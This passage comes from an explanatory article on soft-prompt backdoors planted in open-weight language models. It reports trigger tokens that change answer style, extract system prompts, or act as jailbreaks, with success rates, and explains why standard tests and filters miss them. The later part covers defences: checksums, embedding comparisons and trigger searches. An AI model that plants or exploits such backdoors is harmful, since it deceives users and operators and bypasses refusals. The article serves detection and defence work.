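- In another version, the models answered the question but changed the style of the answer, in 84 to 99 of 100 cases depending on the model and the questions. A variant that wove a false political claim into natural-sounding answers worked less reliably.
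- The trigger made the models reveal their system prompts word for word in 96 to 100 of 100 cases. Companies often want to keep these instructions confidential.
- As a jailbreak, the trigger worked on 96 of 100 harmful requests with the smaller Vicuna, 95 with the larger one, 82 with Mistral and 60 with Llama 2. Using five trigger tokens instead of one raised the figure for Llama 2 to 88.

For the jailbreak, a reply counted as a success if the model didn't refuse and gave a reasonable answer. The researchers checked only a random subset of replies by hand, so these rates may be somewhat too high.

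The jailbreak adds the most risk when a company builds a public service on a tampered model. An outsider who knows the trigger can then get past the model's refusals by typing an ordinary token, without needing the weights or a server that accepts vectors. The company's filters may still catch the request or the reply.

Storing a jailbreak soft prompt under a token also removes the need for special software, so someone could share the model with people who have little skill. But those people can already download altered models that need no trigger, so this use adds very little risk.

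Ordinary testing would not reveal the tampering. The altered models got exactly the same scores as the originals on a standard set of language tasks, as expected when the trigger never appears. Yang and colleagues also tested a filter that removes words that seem out of place in the input. It caught 99% of the triggers when the trigger was an odd character, but only 3% when it was an everyday expression of thanks. However, ordinary users will set off an everyday trigger by accident and may notice that something is wrong.

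Many people get models from third parties. Yang and colleagues report that the original Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, and that a compressed version from a single user had about 248,000. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution. This gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to find out who was responsible.

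A distributor who wants to plant hidden behaviour could also fine-tune the model, so the added risk here again depends on what soft prompts offer beyond fine-tuning. A planted soft prompt needs only a handful of examples and little computation, and it leaves the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Fine-tuning can plant more complicated behaviour but may also change how the model acts when the trigger is absent. Soft prompts therefore seem to add more to this threat than to ordinary jailbreaking, although how much depends on whether people check what they download.

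### Checking a download

Yang and colleagues advise users to verify where a model comes from. The simplest precaution is to download it from the original developer. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, users can also confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical to the original. A matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer released it, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer.

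If the copy is supposed to have the same weights as the original, the user can compare the two directly. For each token *i*, let *eᵢ* be its embedding in the original and *e′ᵢ* its embedding in the copy. The relative change is

$$d_i = \frac{\lVert e'_i - e_i \rVert}{\lVert e_i \rVert}$$

In an unaltered copy, every *dᵢ* is 0. A planted soft prompt makes *dᵢ* nonzero for one or a few tokens, so it is easier to find than a fine-tune that changes millions of weights slightly. A trigger that isn't already in the vocabulary also requires a change to the file that lists the tokens.

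Compressed copies of a model are harder to check because rounding changes every embedding a little. A planted vector should stand out if it is far from the original one. But Khashabi and colleagues showed that soft prompts can stay close to chosen words and still work, so a careful attacker might be able to hide a planted vector among the rounding errors. The safest solution is to download the original model and compress it oneself. Openly fine-tuned copies are even harder to check because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

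*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers eighteen models, gives some support for comparing a model's weights with reference weights. The small edits that the researchers tested could remain visible in such a comparison, even when they were designed to evade checks of the model's activations. The researchers do not claim that a comparison would catch every such attack.

Without a trustworthy original, a user could search for triggers by adding each token in turn to a set of test questions and looking for sudden changes in the answers. This is feasible for single tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, but a two-token trigger would take far more computation to find because there are about a billion possible pairs. The test questions also have to include requests that the model would otherwise refuse, since a planted jailbreak may affect only those.
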